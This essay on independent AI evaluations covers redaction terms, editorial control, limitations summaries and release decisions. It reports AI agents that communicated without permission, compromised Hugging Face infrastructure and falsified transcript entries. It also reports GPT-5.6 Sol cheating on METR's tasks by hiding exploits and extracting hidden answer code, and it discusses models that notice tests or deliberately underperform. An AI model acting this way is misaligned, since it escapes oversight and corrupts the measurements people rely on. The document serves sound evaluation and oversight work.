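OpenAI asked for the question about the test. The other questions resemble ones METR had already published for such investigations. OpenAI and METR agreed not to cover whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, or whether its own investigation and planned fixes were adequate. OpenAI also set the period covered, 26 June to 13 July. The company says agents had been communicating without permission during training since May, and that the compromise of its own infrastructure continued after 13 July.

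The investigators were due to spend two days on site, ending on 31 July. They worked from about 285 transcripts, each recording what one agent did and how it reasoned. In their first report to OpenAI, they raised questions about how the company had compiled the data, and OpenAI invited them back on 5 and 6 August to resolve these and run more experiments. OpenAI explained that it had compiled the data by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a search tends to find agents that joined the attack and miss those that talked with them or held back, which could have distorted the investigators' picture of how the whole group behaved.

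In their second report, they noted that the data were still incomplete. OpenAI invited them a third time, on 15 and 16 August, and gave them 1,196 transcripts that it had selected with a simple search for agents that used the main channel of communication. With the earlier set, which overlapped with this one, they had about 1,300 transcripts. They say that both return visits substantially deepened their understanding and led them to revise the report significantly. On the third visit, for example, they learned that a word in the agents' messages, which they had taken to mean a phase of a project, was an agent's name. A report published after the two planned days might well have contained that mistake.

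Some gaps remained in the investigators' data. They picked 100 messages at random, tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it, and from this estimate that they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the main channel. Most transcripts lacked a small part of what the agent had done, and over 7% contained entries that agents had falsified as small experiments. OpenAI attested that it had not redacted the transcripts, and the investigators noticed no sign that it had. They couldn't query the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and closed even to its own researchers. They also had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure and saw only the data OpenAI gave them, though it provided more on several occasions when they asked. Throughout the report, they write "OpenAI stated" before facts taken from the company, which helps readers separate these from the investigators'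 own findings.

OpenAI made few redactions, but not all were minor. It cut some figures about the quantity of data and part of one agent's name. The investigators' private report to OpenAI contained over 100 word-for-word extracts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only thirty of them in the public version, citing intellectual property. The investigators paraphrased some of the others in curly brackets, so readers can still follow the argument and see where the original words are missing. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model, an internal research model. This cut matters more to the public because that model accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack, and people might reasonably want to know what OpenAI was using it for.

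In a redaction summary statement on the front page, the investigators write that, except where they note otherwise in the report, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". They explain that they negotiated with OpenAI over how to describe each redaction. They used the statement to tell readers whether OpenAI had redacted anything important that the two sides could not agree how to describe.

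OpenAI gave feedback beyond its redactions, and in response the investigators made corrections and edits to "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone". Such edits could range from clarifying a paragraph to moving a worrying finding out of the summary, and readers can't tell which kind was more common. OpenAI also wrote its own report on the incident, drawing partly on the investigators' work. The investigators didn't see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their scope.

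The investigators write in a footnote that METR's work depends on good relationships with companies, and that they knew their report might discourage developers from calling in outsiders after future incidents. They say these considerations "impacted judgment calls" as they drafted and edited the report and agreed on redactions. They stand by their substantive claims and conclusions, and they praise OpenAI for answering questions and sharing data during a busy period.

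The footnote shows that a developer can influence a report without asking for anything. This influence most likely affects emphasis, which matters because many people read only the summary. The footnote gives no reason to think that any finding is false, and much of the report is unflattering to OpenAI.

### The negotiations of October 2026

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI agreed that assessors should have "editorial independence". But both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two unnamed people familiar with the talks, cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (13 October 2026). They said the companies still wanted strict editorial control on 5 October. One person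 said that by 8 October Anthropic's position with some evaluators seemed to have changed.

These people said the companies worried most that embedded evaluators would carry secrets to a competitor. One of them described two measures under discussion. Company employees could watch the embedded teams work, and an evaluator embedded at one company could be barred from working at another at the same time. Both measures would reduce leaks but would also weaken the evaluation somewhat. An employee is unlikely to speak freely in an interview while a colleague watches. With only a few dozen evaluators worldwide, a rule against working for two companies at once would soon leave some developers without an experienced evaluator. It would also make it harder for one team to compare developers using the same methods.

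Anthropic told Reuters that the claim about seeking significant control did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it has worked with before control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they publish. With new evaluators, it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports while they learn how its models operate and the two sides build a working relationship. This confirms that Anthropic wants to approve the whole text in some cases. Anthropic did not say which terms apply to Faculty, its first embedded evaluator. In September, it had said that the details of how evaluators would report their findings were still being worked out.

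Treating new and experienced evaluators differently makes some sense, because an experienced evaluator is less likely to misread a result or accidentally reveal a secret. But a new evaluator most needs the developer's goodwill, and its first report may shape what it thinks it can publish without losing that goodwill. Anthropic could limit this problem by announcing when an evaluator stops being new, perhaps after one report, and by requiring every report before then to mention the right of approval.

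OpenAI replied that it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said that its standard practice is to redact confidential information and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions. This is less control than OpenAI described in November 2025, when it wrote that it reviewed and approved publications, and less than it required of METR in June 2026. OpenAI may have changed its policy over the summer, or it may have meant only that it now limits approval to confidential material. An amended version of its standard contract would settle the question.

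Reuters also saw a contract that bars an evaluator from publishing confidential information in its report without the company's consent. Technology companies commonly impose such terms on firms they work with. How much this restricts an evaluator depends on the definition of confidential information. Under the definition in OpenAI's 2025 excerpts, an evaluator would need consent to publish nearly any result from an unreleased model.

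Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence told Reuters that evaluators understand, even if nobody says so, that they give something up in return for privileged access. The footnote in the Hugging Face report is a good example.

### Publication terms of the embedded assessments

When OpenAI announced its four embedded assessors in November, it said public reporting by independent assessors could give people "a clearer view" of how companies manage risks, ITPro reports. The publication terms differ between assessors, which Mother Jones takes as a sign that OpenAI dictates them. Different work may need different terms, but the variation means readers have to check each agreement separately.

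Apollo Research will publish its own conclusions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind the conclusions, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable", in Apollo's words as quoted by Zvi. Apollo can then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

This rule stops OpenAI from cutting a finding on the stated ground that it is embarrassing. It does less when an unfavourable finding rests on confidential evidence, as it often will. Suppose Apollo found that a training task had rewarded a model for hiding its errors. The proof would be in the task's code and reward records, both of which OpenAI could fairly call intellectual property. Apollo could still publish its conclusion, but if OpenAI disputed it in public, Apollo could not show the evidence, while OpenAI could release whichever parts supported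 its own side.

The terms are also unclear about who decides when OpenAI and an evaluator disagree over a redaction. Apollo and Transluce both write that OpenAI can "request" redactions, which suggests that the evaluators could refuse. But Transluce also warns that this could limit its ability to share the full evidence for its claims, and EconoTimes reports that OpenAI may remove confidential information from Apollo's final report. Transluce's disputes over redactions go through the same escalation process as its disputes over access, which ends with the Safety and Security Committee. A published agreement should state whose decision stands if escalation fails.

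A separate rule covers what Apollo learns from conversations with OpenAI's employees. Apollo can publish this information only if it can establish it independently or OpenAI provides an attestation, a formal statement confirming what the employee said. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report that it declined and explain how this limits the conclusions.

Confirmation is useful because employees misremember things or know only part of a system, and a careless remark shouldn't become a published finding about the company. An attestation also commits OpenAI to a claim in a way that an engineer's remark doesn't. But interviews are most valuable for facts that nobody wrote down. If an engineer tells Apollo that her team skipped a safety check to meet a deadline, there may be no record of the omission, and OpenAI can decline to attest to it, perhaps because its managers remember the week differently.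 Unless Apollo could also describe the subject, readers would learn only that it had asked for confirmation of something and not received it, and they couldn't tell whether the matter was serious.

Transluce has editorial control over its report, with two restrictions. OpenAI has the right to request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models. Transluce will have access to at least one such model during its six weeks at OpenAI, so its staff could find a serious problem in that model and be unable to tell the public.

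The bar on publishing results from unreleased models covers the kind of model that has caused some of the most serious trouble. OpenAI described the main model in the Hugging Face attack as a research model that it did not intend for production. If Transluce's terms had applied to that investigation, Wijk and colleagues could have reported only on the roughly 5% of agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was publicly available. OpenAI has an ordinary commercial reason for the bar, since competitors can learn what it is working on from an unreleased model's results. That reason mostly disappears if OpenAI later releases the model, but it is unclear from Transluce's announcement whether the results could then be published.

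The Safety and Security Committee will receive the unredacted findings. This is a real protection, because people who oversee OpenAI will be able to read about the internal-only model, compare the full findings with the public report, and ask managers to explain a suspicious redaction. The public benefits only indirectly, because the committee has no stated duty to report what it did with the findings.

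Both evaluators can describe the conditions they worked under, which is a clear improvement on the contract excerpts that made the terms confidential. Transluce will document its conditions using the AEF-1 standard. Apollo used this right in December, when it complained about its narrowed scope. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the complaint a mischaracterisation. Readers can't decide between the two on the public statements alone. They would need to see what the agreement says about scope, and its text would be much more useful for this than a right to describe the terms.

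### Weighing confidentiality against editorial independence

Developers need much less control over some kinds of confidential information than others. The clearest example is detail that could help someone make a weapon or carry out a cyberattack, because a responsible evaluator also wants to keep it out of print. SecureBio withholds such material on its own judgement. A developer may know that a harmless-looking detail completes a set of dangerous instructions, but it can tell the evaluator if it sees the draft in advance.

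Security is a stronger reason for redaction. A report that explains how a model evaded a monitor may help others evade it until the developer fixes the flaw. After the fix, there is little reason for secrecy, so the time limit on redactions in the AI Evaluator Forum's letter suits such material.

Trade secrets are harder to handle, because they can stay valuable for years and often overlap with evidence about risk. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions. For example, details of how OpenAI rewards its models during training would interest both competitors and anyone trying to find out whether the rewards taught a model to cheat. Less precise wording can sometimes satisfy both sides. An evaluator could report that a model earned rewards on tasks where it had evaded the checks, and roughly how often, without describing the tasks.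 The paraphrases in the Hugging Face report work in a similar way.

There is also a good argument that redaction rights help readers. If evaluators could publish everything they saw, developers would show them less. OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues more than a thousand unredacted transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, and it would probably have hesitated if they could have published them all. The judgement of an evaluator with that much access can be more useful than a fully published report by someone who could only chat with the model. But this argument depends on the evaluator being free to state its conclusions, because if the developer can remove those too, readers get neither the evidence nor the evaluator's judgement of it.

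None of these considerations supports giving developers approval over the whole text. Redaction protects secrets and dangerous detail, and comments deal with errors. Approval adds the power to withhold material that is not secret, dangerous or wrong. Developers could rightly answer that a mistaken alarm from an inexperienced evaluator would do lasting damage, especially to a company preparing to go public, and that a rebuttal never fully undoes the effect of the original claim. This is a real drawback of editorial independence, but companies already run the same risk with journalists and financial analysts, who don't need their permission to publish.

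A statement about redactions, like the one on the front of the Hugging Face report, partly makes up for the missing material, because people who saw that material are telling readers it wouldn't change the conclusions. The statement also discourages a developer from cutting crucial evidence, because the evaluator would then have to change it, and a warning on the front page might attract more attention than the evidence.

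Readers still can't check the conclusions against the missing evidence, so they have to trust the evaluator's judgement of what was important. The evaluator's assurance can also cover less than it first appears to. Wijk and colleagues vouched for the redactions' effect on "our conclusions", which answered seven agreed questions, and how the behaviour arose in training was not one of them. The context OpenAI cut about the main model's training could therefore be unimportant to those conclusions and still matter a good deal to the public.

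A redaction statement also covers only what the developer removed. It does not cover findings that the evaluator played down after the developer commented, or findings that were left out because the subject was barred from the start. Evaluators could address some of these gaps by giving their draft conclusions to an independent body, such as a government institute, before the developer sees them. That body could later confirm whether the conclusions had changed, without revealing anything confidential.

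Even this would not reveal what an evaluator left out of the first draft to avoid discouraging developers. In the Hugging Face case, readers know about that pressure only because the investigators chose to mention it.

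## What the evaluation could not show

The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in reported roughly how much of the agents' activity was missing from their data. Every evaluation has gaps, even when the developer has cut nothing from the report, and the evaluator accounts for them in the limitations summary. In a useful summary, the evaluator names each limit, says whether it makes the risk look smaller or larger, and identifies the conclusion it weakens.

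A general disclaimer does none of this. Suppose an evaluator tests how well a model can hack into computer networks and writes:

> These evaluations have limitations. They may not capture every risk, and readers should interpret the results with caution.

That is true of every evaluation ever run, so it gives readers no reason to trust this one more or less than any other. The same evaluator could have written:

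> The model completed 12 of our 40 tasks. It refused another nine, and the developer did not give us a version without refusals. We counted these as failures, so someone who gets past the refusals may do better than our score suggests. We lost six of our eight days to a software fault, which left little time to improve our prompts and also makes the model look weaker. Both problems weaken our conclusion that the model cannot complete the ten hardest tasks. Our target networks had no defenders, which makes the model look more dangerous than it would be against a well-run company.

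Readers who know which way each limit skews the results can work out which conclusions still hold. If a badly prompted model completed 12 tasks, a well-prompted one can presumably complete at least those 12, so poor prompting weakens only the evidence about what the model can't do. The lack of defenders has the opposite effect. A model that can't break into an undefended network would probably fail against a defended one too, but success against an undefended network is weaker evidence that the model could break into a real company's. If the evaluator can't tell the direction, as AISI couldn't when it suspected that GPT-6 Astra had noticed the simulation, the summary should say that the error could go either way.

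### Time, elicitation and access

When evaluators have too little time, a model usually looks safer than it would with more testing. But a rushed evaluation can also leave a false alarm uncorrected, because it takes time to check whether an alarming score came from a badly graded task.

The developer's own staff also need time to decide what the results mean. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. One criterion is that developers state how long the relevant teams had to consider the results before release. They point out that in some past releases the teams had a few hours or days.

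Weak elicitation also makes a model look less capable than it is. McCaslin and colleagues cite research in which single techniques, such as training a model to use tools, raised benchmark scores to levels that rival those of significantly larger models. To judge whether the testers did enough, readers need to know how many prompts the testers tried, how many hours they spent and how much computation they allowed per task, because a statement like "we used custom prompts" could describe an afternoon of work or two months of it.

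Elicitation can also make a model look too capable. If testers try fifty prompts on the same 100 questions and report the best score, part of that score is luck. *Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, therefore recommends dividing the questions into three separate sets: two to five questions for early exploration, typically 70–80% for tuning the prompts, and 20–30% that the testers don't look at until the final run. The network says that failing to keep the final set separate is one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

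An evaluator may also unknowingly test a degraded copy of the model. The company hosting the model may compress it to save money or run it with faulty settings, and evaluators can't identify either problem from the overall score. The network advises evaluators to compare their first few results with the developer's published scores and investigate any large difference. If the hosted copy performs worse than the one other people can use, the test will understate the risk.

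When a developer refuses access, the summary should name what the evaluator asked for and the question it therefore couldn't answer. Testing a model only with its safeguards doesn't always make it look safer, because the version without them can score lower on dangerous tasks. McCaslin and colleagues note that OpenAI's o1 scored better on two chemical and biological tests with its safeguards than without them, perhaps because the extra training that removed the refusals also damaged the model's skills. They recommend testing both versions.

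### How much a clean result proves

The calculation for the invented laboratory's 100 attempts generalises to n trials with no failures, a failure being an answer that would help someone do harm. If the true chance of failure in each trial is p, the chance of a clean result is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives

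p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

When an evaluation finds no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 26% for 10 trials, 3% for 100 and 0.3% for 1,000. With 30 or more trials, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer. Ten trials without a failure are therefore compatible with a model that fails a quarter of the time, and lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials without a failure.

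The formula for this bound depends on several assumptions, most of which would make it understate the risk if they were false. NIST's *New Report*, which introduces a publication on statistical models for evaluation, warns that common ways of analysing benchmark results may rely on implicit assumptions. The assumptions behind this bound are easy to state.

The bound holds only if the trials are independent. If an evaluator asks ten questions ten times each, and the model nearly always answers a given question the same way, the 100 trials provide little more information than ten would. The bound is then close to 26%, although it would still be accurate to report that the model passed 100 trials.

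The trials must also resemble the use that readers care about. ISED similarly notes that benchmark scores are informative mainly as evidence of how the model would do on other, relevantly similar questions. A bound based on questions from polite biology students applies to such questions, but it is very weak evidence of how the model would respond to an attacker who searches for the one wording that works.

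The upper bound on the failure rate holds only if whoever marks the answers catches every failure. If an automated marker misses half of them, 100 trials with no recorded failures give a bound of about 6% instead of 3%. The evaluator must also count every trial, including any that looked like a glitch, and the model must behave in the test as it would elsewhere.

Even when all of this holds, the bound applies only to a single attempt. At a failure rate of 3%, someone who makes 50 independent attempts has a 78% chance of at least one success. Whether 3% is reassuring therefore depends on how many attempts a user can make before the developer closes the account.

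An average score can hide important failures. McCaslin and colleagues expect both the average and the highest score to be informative in most cases, because a single dangerous answer could have serious consequences. They also want reports to include the number of runs and a measure of uncertainty.

### Tests that the model recognises, and tests unlike real use

The network advises evaluators to report cases in which a model's output mentions a suspicion that it is being tested, and to discuss how this might affect the result. An evaluator could also report results separately for runs with and without such a mention. Suppose a model misbehaves in 14 of 200 runs, or 7%. If the suspicion appears in 80 of the 200 runs and the model misbehaves in 2 of those 80, the rate is 2.5% in those runs and 10% in the other 120. The 10% figure is probably the better guide to ordinary use.

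The comparison is still only a guide, because the two groups of runs may differ in other ways and a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. As the network acknowledges, measuring this unstated awareness is an open research problem, so a summary shouldn't present the fact that a model never mentioned the test as proof that it didn't notice.

The tasks in tests also differ from those in real use. McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example of a multiple-choice test on troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Answering such questions is probably much easier than helping someone at a laboratory bench. The imaginary evaluators therefore treat a score below 60%, the average for science undergraduates, as strong evidence that the model lacks expert skill, and a higher score as only minor evidence that it has that skill. They registered the threshold with an outside party before the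 test. This is a good way to handle the gap between tests and real use, because the evaluators decide in advance which results the gap would make weaker evidence.

### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

In its June 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had to deal with a limitation that ruined its main measurement. METR had the final checkpoint and could read the model's raw chain of thought, so it avoided several of the problems above. It wanted to measure the model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take on tasks that the model completes half the time. The software task suite, which METR had expanded in January (METR, 2026), contains 228 tasks, 31 of which take a skilled person eight hours or longer.

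METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR scored the model's cheating. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software.

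| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | METR considers its tasks unreliable at this length |

A hypothetical example shows why the estimates differ so much. Suppose a model attempts twelve tasks that each take a person 16 hours, solves four honestly, fails four and cheats on four. Its success rate is 33% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if it counts as success, and 50% if the evaluator discards those attempts. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate falls to 50%, so it is below 16 hours under the first scoring method and above 16 hours under the second. It is perhaps far above, because the suite has few longer tasks to show where success starts to fall.

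Each way of handling the cheating attempts has its own bias. Counting them as failures may understate what the model can do, because a model that takes a shortcut might have been able to finish the task honestly. Counting them as successes overstates the model's software skill, because it found the answer without working it out. Discarding them may also overstate the model's ability, because models may cheat most on the tasks they find hardest, which would leave easier tasks in the sample. Discarding them also left METR with no data for several of its informative long tasks. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is about five and a half years of 40-hour weeks.

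Readers would judge the model very differently depending on which of these estimates they saw. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, 11.3 hours is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. METR published all three estimates and wrote that it considers none of them a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. Even the standard estimate is less precise than METR's earlier one for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The top of the range for GPT-5.6 Sol is eight times the bottom, compared with less than five times for the earlier model, whose range was 75 to 350 minutes.

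METR believes that the prompts in its agent software and the exact wording of the tasks can also influence how often a model cheats. The high rate is therefore evidence about GPT-5.6 Sol under these instructions, and different wording might have led to fewer attempts spoiled by cheating.

Even so, METR doesn't believe that the model would enable fully automated AI research and development, or that it meets the Critical threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. METR based this view on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which suggested that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

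That judgement seems reasonable, but it is less independent than a measurement would have been. The benchmark scores came from the developer, and the trend is poor evidence of whether this model departed from it. METR disclosed both sources, so readers can see that the conclusion still stood after the measurement failed, and what it now depends on.

METR's conclusion was about the Critical threshold for self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published about two weeks later, states that none of the GPT-5.6 models reaches the High threshold, which is lower. METR's conclusion doesn't confirm this, because a model could exceed the High threshold and still fall well short of automating the whole of AI research.

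METR also said that its testing focused on what the model can do, and much less on whether the model is inclined to misbehave. Because OpenAI had the right to block some conclusions, METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". It still strongly supported trying such evaluations without the friction of a formal oversight relationship.

### What the reporting guidance asks for

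STREAM is the most demanding current guidance, though it covers only benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities. It has 28 criteria in six groups: the threat a test relates to, how the test was built and marked, elicitation, the model's performance, a human or other baseline, and the interpretation of the results. A reader can score each criterion as satisfied, partly satisfied or not satisfied. McCaslin and colleagues developed STREAM with advice from 23 experts, including some at AI companies, and they hold that a report must satisfy all 28 criteria to give outsiders enough information for independent scrutiny.

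Information counts only if it appears in the developer's model report. A human baseline published in a separate paper, for example, does not count unless the report repeats it. This rule stops developers from scattering caveats across documents that few people will read together.

The criteria on interpretation are the most useful for a limitations summary. Developers should state what evidence would have changed their conclusion, and whether they registered this in advance. They should describe any notable disagreements about the results and how they handled them, or state that there were none. They should also predict how the model's performance might improve over the next three to six months as people find better ways to use it. If the tested version was not the released one, full marks require an estimate of how the two versions differ in capability, so that readers can tell whether the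 results overstate or understate what the released model can do.

STREAM grades reporting, so a developer could satisfy every criterion while describing a bad test. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge this and warn against using a score to judge whether a model is safe. A full report would at least let a specialist see that the test was bad.

ISED's advice is much shorter and applies to evaluations of every kind. Beyond the minimum list described earlier, ISED asks for confidence intervals on almost all results and warns about saturated tests, on which all good models score too highly to be told apart. ISED also asks evaluators to disclose how far people checked any automated marking. An AI model that counts refusals may misclassify the same kind of answer every time, and running more trials won't correct that.

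The network's July 2026 document is more practical. It is for third-party evaluators who run existing tests with automated marking, and it covers many problems that can arise before the report is written. It says evaluators should run each question several times, because answers can vary even at settings meant to remove randomness. They should also read transcripts of failed or strange runs, keep full logs, and look for cheating by the model, such as searching online for the answers or deleting a check that its code failed.

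But the network's document excludes the interpretation of results, attempts to break safeguards, tests of how models are inclined to behave, and tests of agents that use tools on long tasks. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol as an agent, so neither STREAM nor the network's document was written for that kind of evaluation, although much of the advice in both would still apply.

For agents, the network refers evaluators to NIST AI 800-2, among other sources. CAISI, which is part of NIST, wrote this guidance on automated benchmark tests of language models and sought comments on a first draft until 31 March 2026. The network relies on it throughout, including for its principles that a test should allow fair comparison, reflect real conditions and keep costs under control. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible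 evaluations as "only beginning to emerge". In August, NIST (2026) invited comments on another draft, AI 200-2, from people who write evaluation reports and people who use them, including business decision-makers and procurement specialists, who are the readers most likely to take a score at face value.

### Declared assumptions

A limitations summary mostly covers what went wrong or was missing, but even an evaluation that went to plan depends on assumptions about what its tests can show. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that developers who rely on evaluations as evidence of safety should publish and justify these assumptions, and that outside experts should review the justifications. Barnett and Thiergart both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI.

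For an existing model, they identify three main assumptions: that the evaluators have thought of every relevant way the model could cause harm, that the test tasks are good substitutes for the dangerous ones, and that elicitation has brought out the abilities that matter.

Failure on a safe substitute task shows that a model can't do the dangerous task only if success on the safe one is necessary for success on the dangerous one. For example, an evaluator might assume that anyone making a certain toxin must first purify an ingredient, and find that the model gives poor advice on purification. If the ingredient can be bought already purified, this result shows very little about whether the model could help someone make the toxin.

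Barnett and Thiergart think all three assumptions may be defensible for human misuse. Evaluators can study what malicious people are likely to try, and a developer can give testers more powerful access than the public gets. They see no clear way to justify the second and third assumptions for a model acting on its own, because it might find a route no human would take or deliberately do badly on the test.

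Developers also use evaluations to predict what future models will do, which requires further assumptions. For example, a developer may plan to stop when a model shows an early warning ability. That works only if the warning ability comes before the dangerous one, and if the gap between them is large enough for someone to test a model in between. The two researchers argue that nobody can currently justify either assumption rigorously.

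They want regulation to halt development if developers can't justify the assumptions, and they believe many of the assumptions can't be justified well at present. Developers could reply that no industry's safety tests rest on fully proven assumptions, and that the rule would stop work on models that show no sign of danger. But the case for publishing the assumptions doesn't depend on the case for halting development. With one sentence, such as "we assume that a model unable to do X is also unable to do Y", a developer gives specialists a claim they can challenge.

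### AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to express how much confidence an assessment supports. These differ from the access levels in the scope section, which describe what an evaluator can reach. At the lower assurance levels, the assessor relies heavily on what the company provides and can mostly draw conclusions only about a particular system. At higher levels, the assessor assumes less and examines more of the company.

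| Level | What it involves | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Heavier reliance on company information, mainly about a particular system | The peak of current practice; recommended as a baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on company statements, and a broader look at company-wide risks | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions and wider coverage than AAL-2 | Not yet feasible |
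| AAL-4 | Enough to rule out materially significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

An assessment below AAL-4 can't rule out that the company misled the assessor about something important. A finding of "no evidence of a problem" therefore means less when the evidence came from the company being assessed, even if the company was honest. For example, METR fell back on OpenAI's benchmark scores, a kind of reliance that the lower levels allow.

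An assurance level can't replace a summary of limitations. It indicates how much the assessor trusted the company, but a model can still invalidate the main test by cheating, even when the assessor is careful and has excellent access. A label such as "AAL-2" might also reassure people who don't know that two levels are above it.

Brundage and colleagues want assessors to state the assumptions and conditions under which a finding remains valid, and to withdraw the finding automatically when a key assumption or condition no longer holds. For example, an evaluator might make its finding valid only until the developer gives the model web access. Readers would then know when to stop relying on the report, which they can't learn from an ordinary limitations summary written once.

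### What an evaluator may leave out

All of these, including NIST's AI 800-2, are voluntary guidance or proposals, so an evaluator doesn't break the law by leaving something out. The others differ on what evaluators may withhold and who should see it instead.

| Source | What may stay out of the public report | Who should see it |
|---|---|---|
| STREAM | Details that would create security risks or reveal proprietary methods | An independent party, which attests to the withheld information |
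| ISED | Dangerous test content, attack methods, and test sets that could leak into training data | Trusted bodies such as government institutes; the developer, where it needs the details to fix a problem |
| International network | Test questions and answers, to prevent leaks into training data | The evaluator keeps full logs |
| Barnett and Thiergart | Assumptions or justifications that would be unsafe to publish | Outside experts |
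| Brundage and colleagues | Sensitive information, through a summary or redacted version | The company's board and executives, and sometimes regulators |

STREAM's condition gives the public the most protection, because it requires someone other than the developer to vouch for the missing part. It is also practical, since several developers already share many details of their evaluations with bodies such as national AI safety institutes, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025). The attestation's value is limited by the institute's access and time, so it should specify what the institute saw.

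Evaluators can often describe withheld material without revealing its sensitive details. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate this with an invented test question about modifying a pathogen. They black out the pathogen and the laboratory steps but keep the question's structure, the approximate length of the missing text and the question's difficulty relative to the rest of the test. ISED suggests describing how evaluators built and checked a secret set of questions, possibly with made-up examples.

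Most entries in a limitations summary are safe to publish. Knowing that a model refused nine tasks or that the testers lost six days would not help anyone build a weapon. The exception is an untested weakness. If an evaluator knows of a promising way around a safeguard but had no time to try it, publishing the method could lead attackers to it. The evaluator can give the details to the developer and a government institute, and tell the public that the safeguard test left out one known type of attack.

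## How findings bear on release decisions

The developer decides what to do about an evaluation, however good it is. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that outside assessments help inform its deployment decisions. That would be true whether a finding stopped a release or an executive read the finding and released the model anyway. To tell these cases apart, readers need to know whether the findings arrived before the decision, which body inside the company received them, what changed because of them, and where the developer disagreed.

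The date of a finding shows whether it arrived in time to affect the release decision. A finding that arrives after launch can still lead the developer to restrict the model or train the next one differently. Who receives a finding also matters, because a research team can improve a test but usually can't postpone a launch. Transluce's unredacted findings, for example, will go to the OpenAI committee that oversees safety.

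After an outside evaluation, a developer may change the model, its safeguards, the launch plan or only the wording of a report. Readers need to know which of these changed and whether anyone outside the company checked the change. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5, AISI found a universal jailbreak, a technique for getting past the model's safeguards on a wide range of requests, after six hours of expert work. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, OpenAI says it fixed the problem and that its own outside testers confirmed the fix. AISI's finding evidently had an effect, but AISI, which was best placed to judge the fix, couldn't verify the final configuration.

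Developers have less reason to publish their disagreements with evaluators than anything else about a review. If a developer reports only the advice it followed, every review will look successful.

### The review of OpenAI's gpt-oss experiments

The fullest public record of these four facts concerns gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. In 2025, OpenAI retrained it to test whether a malicious user could make the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, cross the High threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework for biological and chemical weapons or for cyberattacks. METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang reviewed the method.

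METR describes the scope of its review as intentionally narrow. OpenAI would consider a recommendation only if it improved elicitation or added a test, was relevant to catastrophic risk, and could be done within 14 business days using obtainable data. METR did not assess the model's overall capabilities or the merits of releasing its weights. OpenAI also did not ask METR to consider better-resourced actors, such as a biology start-up that retrained the model heavily and then published the new weights.

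The 14-day limit was practical, since advice that takes three months to follow is likely to go unused. But it also meant that reviewers could only raise questions that fit the launch schedule. This would have ruled out a laboratory study with human volunteers, however much it might have revealed.

OpenAI gave the reviewers an early draft of its paper, details of the fine-tuning data, and transcripts from a trial run on an older model, o4-mini. OpenAI says in the gpt-oss model card that it also held a one-hour question session with the paper's authors. It then ran the experiments on gpt-oss-120b after receiving the reviewers' advice. The advice came unusually early, in time to affect both the evidence and the release decision.

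METR's recommendations went to OpenAI's researchers and its Safety Advisory Group. The group reviewed the testing and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either area, even after fine-tuning. Readers don't know how much weight the group gave METR's recommendations.

METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its account to OpenAI for approval. It says OpenAI's review led to one material edit but did not change its conclusions. METR had compared the published paper with an earlier draft to show how OpenAI responded to one recommendation. OpenAI treats drafts as confidential, so it asked METR to remove the comparison. The cut was small, but comparing drafts is about the most direct way to show what an outside review changed.

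### Which recommendations OpenAI adopted

METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as high-urgency. It writes that, according to the model card, OpenAI incorporated nine of the 17, but METR's own count is eight.

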